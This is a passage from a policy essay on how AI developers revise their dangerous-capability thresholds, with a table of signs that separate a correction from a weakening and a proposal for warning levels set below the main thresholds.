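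The revision narrowed the threshold in some respects but widened it in another. The February text required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the current one requires consequences comparable to or worse than COVID-19, so a model could now cross the threshold by enabling a less destructive weapon. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic described the revision as a "clarification". That word is too mild, because the revision could move some models up and others down.

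### Correction or weakening

Developers need to be able to revise thresholds, because the first versions rested on guesses about models that did not exist. Mowshowitz agrees that rules which can never become more lenient will never be strict in the first place. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to cross one. A reader can look for several signs:

| Sign | Suggests a correction | Suggests a weakening |
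|---|---|---|
| Timing | No model is close to the threshold | A model is about to cross it |
| Reason | New evidence about the threat | A general appeal to clarity or flexibility |
| Dropped cases | Another tier covers them | No tier covers them |
| Current models | The developer grades them under both wordings | It uses only the new wording |
| Safeguards | They stay the same or get stronger | They become looser at the same time |

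No single sign is decisive when judging a revised grade. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its AI Safety Level 3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level of protection, as a precaution. The timing looks bad, but there was a specific reason for the change. The biological threat in question involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a flaw in the safeguards than through theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable, though it would have been more convincing if it had been made six months earlier.

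xAI's case is harder to defend. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

The evidence on Anthropic's May 2026 revision is mixed. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every change, and it did not loosen its safeguards, since it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. But its models were already strong in biology, the changelog explains the change in a single clause, and no tier clearly covers help to a team that already has a specialist. The revision seems to define the main danger reasonably but omit a lesser one. Anthropic could answer most of the criticism by grading its recent models under both the old and new wordings.

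A company can also weaken its commitments openly and give a reason. GovAI points out that the February 2026 rewrite turned some of Anthropic's firm commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Readers may reject Anthropic's explanation, but they can see which commitments changed.

Changes are easier to judge when the old text is kept. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each former goal, with its target date and outcome. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of attacking the company's chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties. Anthropic recorded it as complete in October, three months early. Developers should also preserve the original wording of their thresholds. California's law helps by requiring a large developer that materially changes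 its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Warning levels between thresholds

The gap between helping a novice with a known weapon and replacing a world-leading specialist is so large that a model can improve for years without changing grade. When it does change grade, the developer may need new safeguards within weeks. An intermediate grade would give earlier notice. SaferAI's team gave developers with graded thresholds twice as much credit as Google, which had mostly single thresholds at the time.

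How far below the main threshold a warning should sit depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. If *T* is the threshold score on some test, *r* the monthly gain and *d* the number of months of preparation, the warning level should be no higher than

*T* − *r* × *d*

OpenAI's flagship gained about 3 points on the Virology Capabilities Test in the two and a half months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, a safeguard that takes five months to build needs a warning at least 6 points below the threshold. If progress doubled in speed, the same 6 points would buy only two and a half months. (Test scores do not rise this smoothly, so a cautious developer would leave a larger margin.)

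The main objection is that a level with no consequences does little more than label a model, which was largely true of OpenAI's old Low and Medium grades. More levels also mean more boundaries to argue over, and Anthropic already finds it hard to tell whether a model has crossed its existing ones. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, saying that capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

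A warning level can be much easier to measure than a threshold for safeguards, because a false alarm leads only to extra testing. Anthropic adopted one for autonomous abilities in 2024, replacing a threshold that triggered stricter safeguards with a "checkpoint" at which it would test the model further and speed up its preparations. A checkpoint below CB-2 could trigger a separate chemistry assessment, a review by outside specialists and a notice to the government.

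The Chemical Weapons Convention already sets a lower threshold for declaring a plant than for inspecting it. To declare a plant, a company does little more than fill in a form, and inspectors then know where the plant is before they need to visit.
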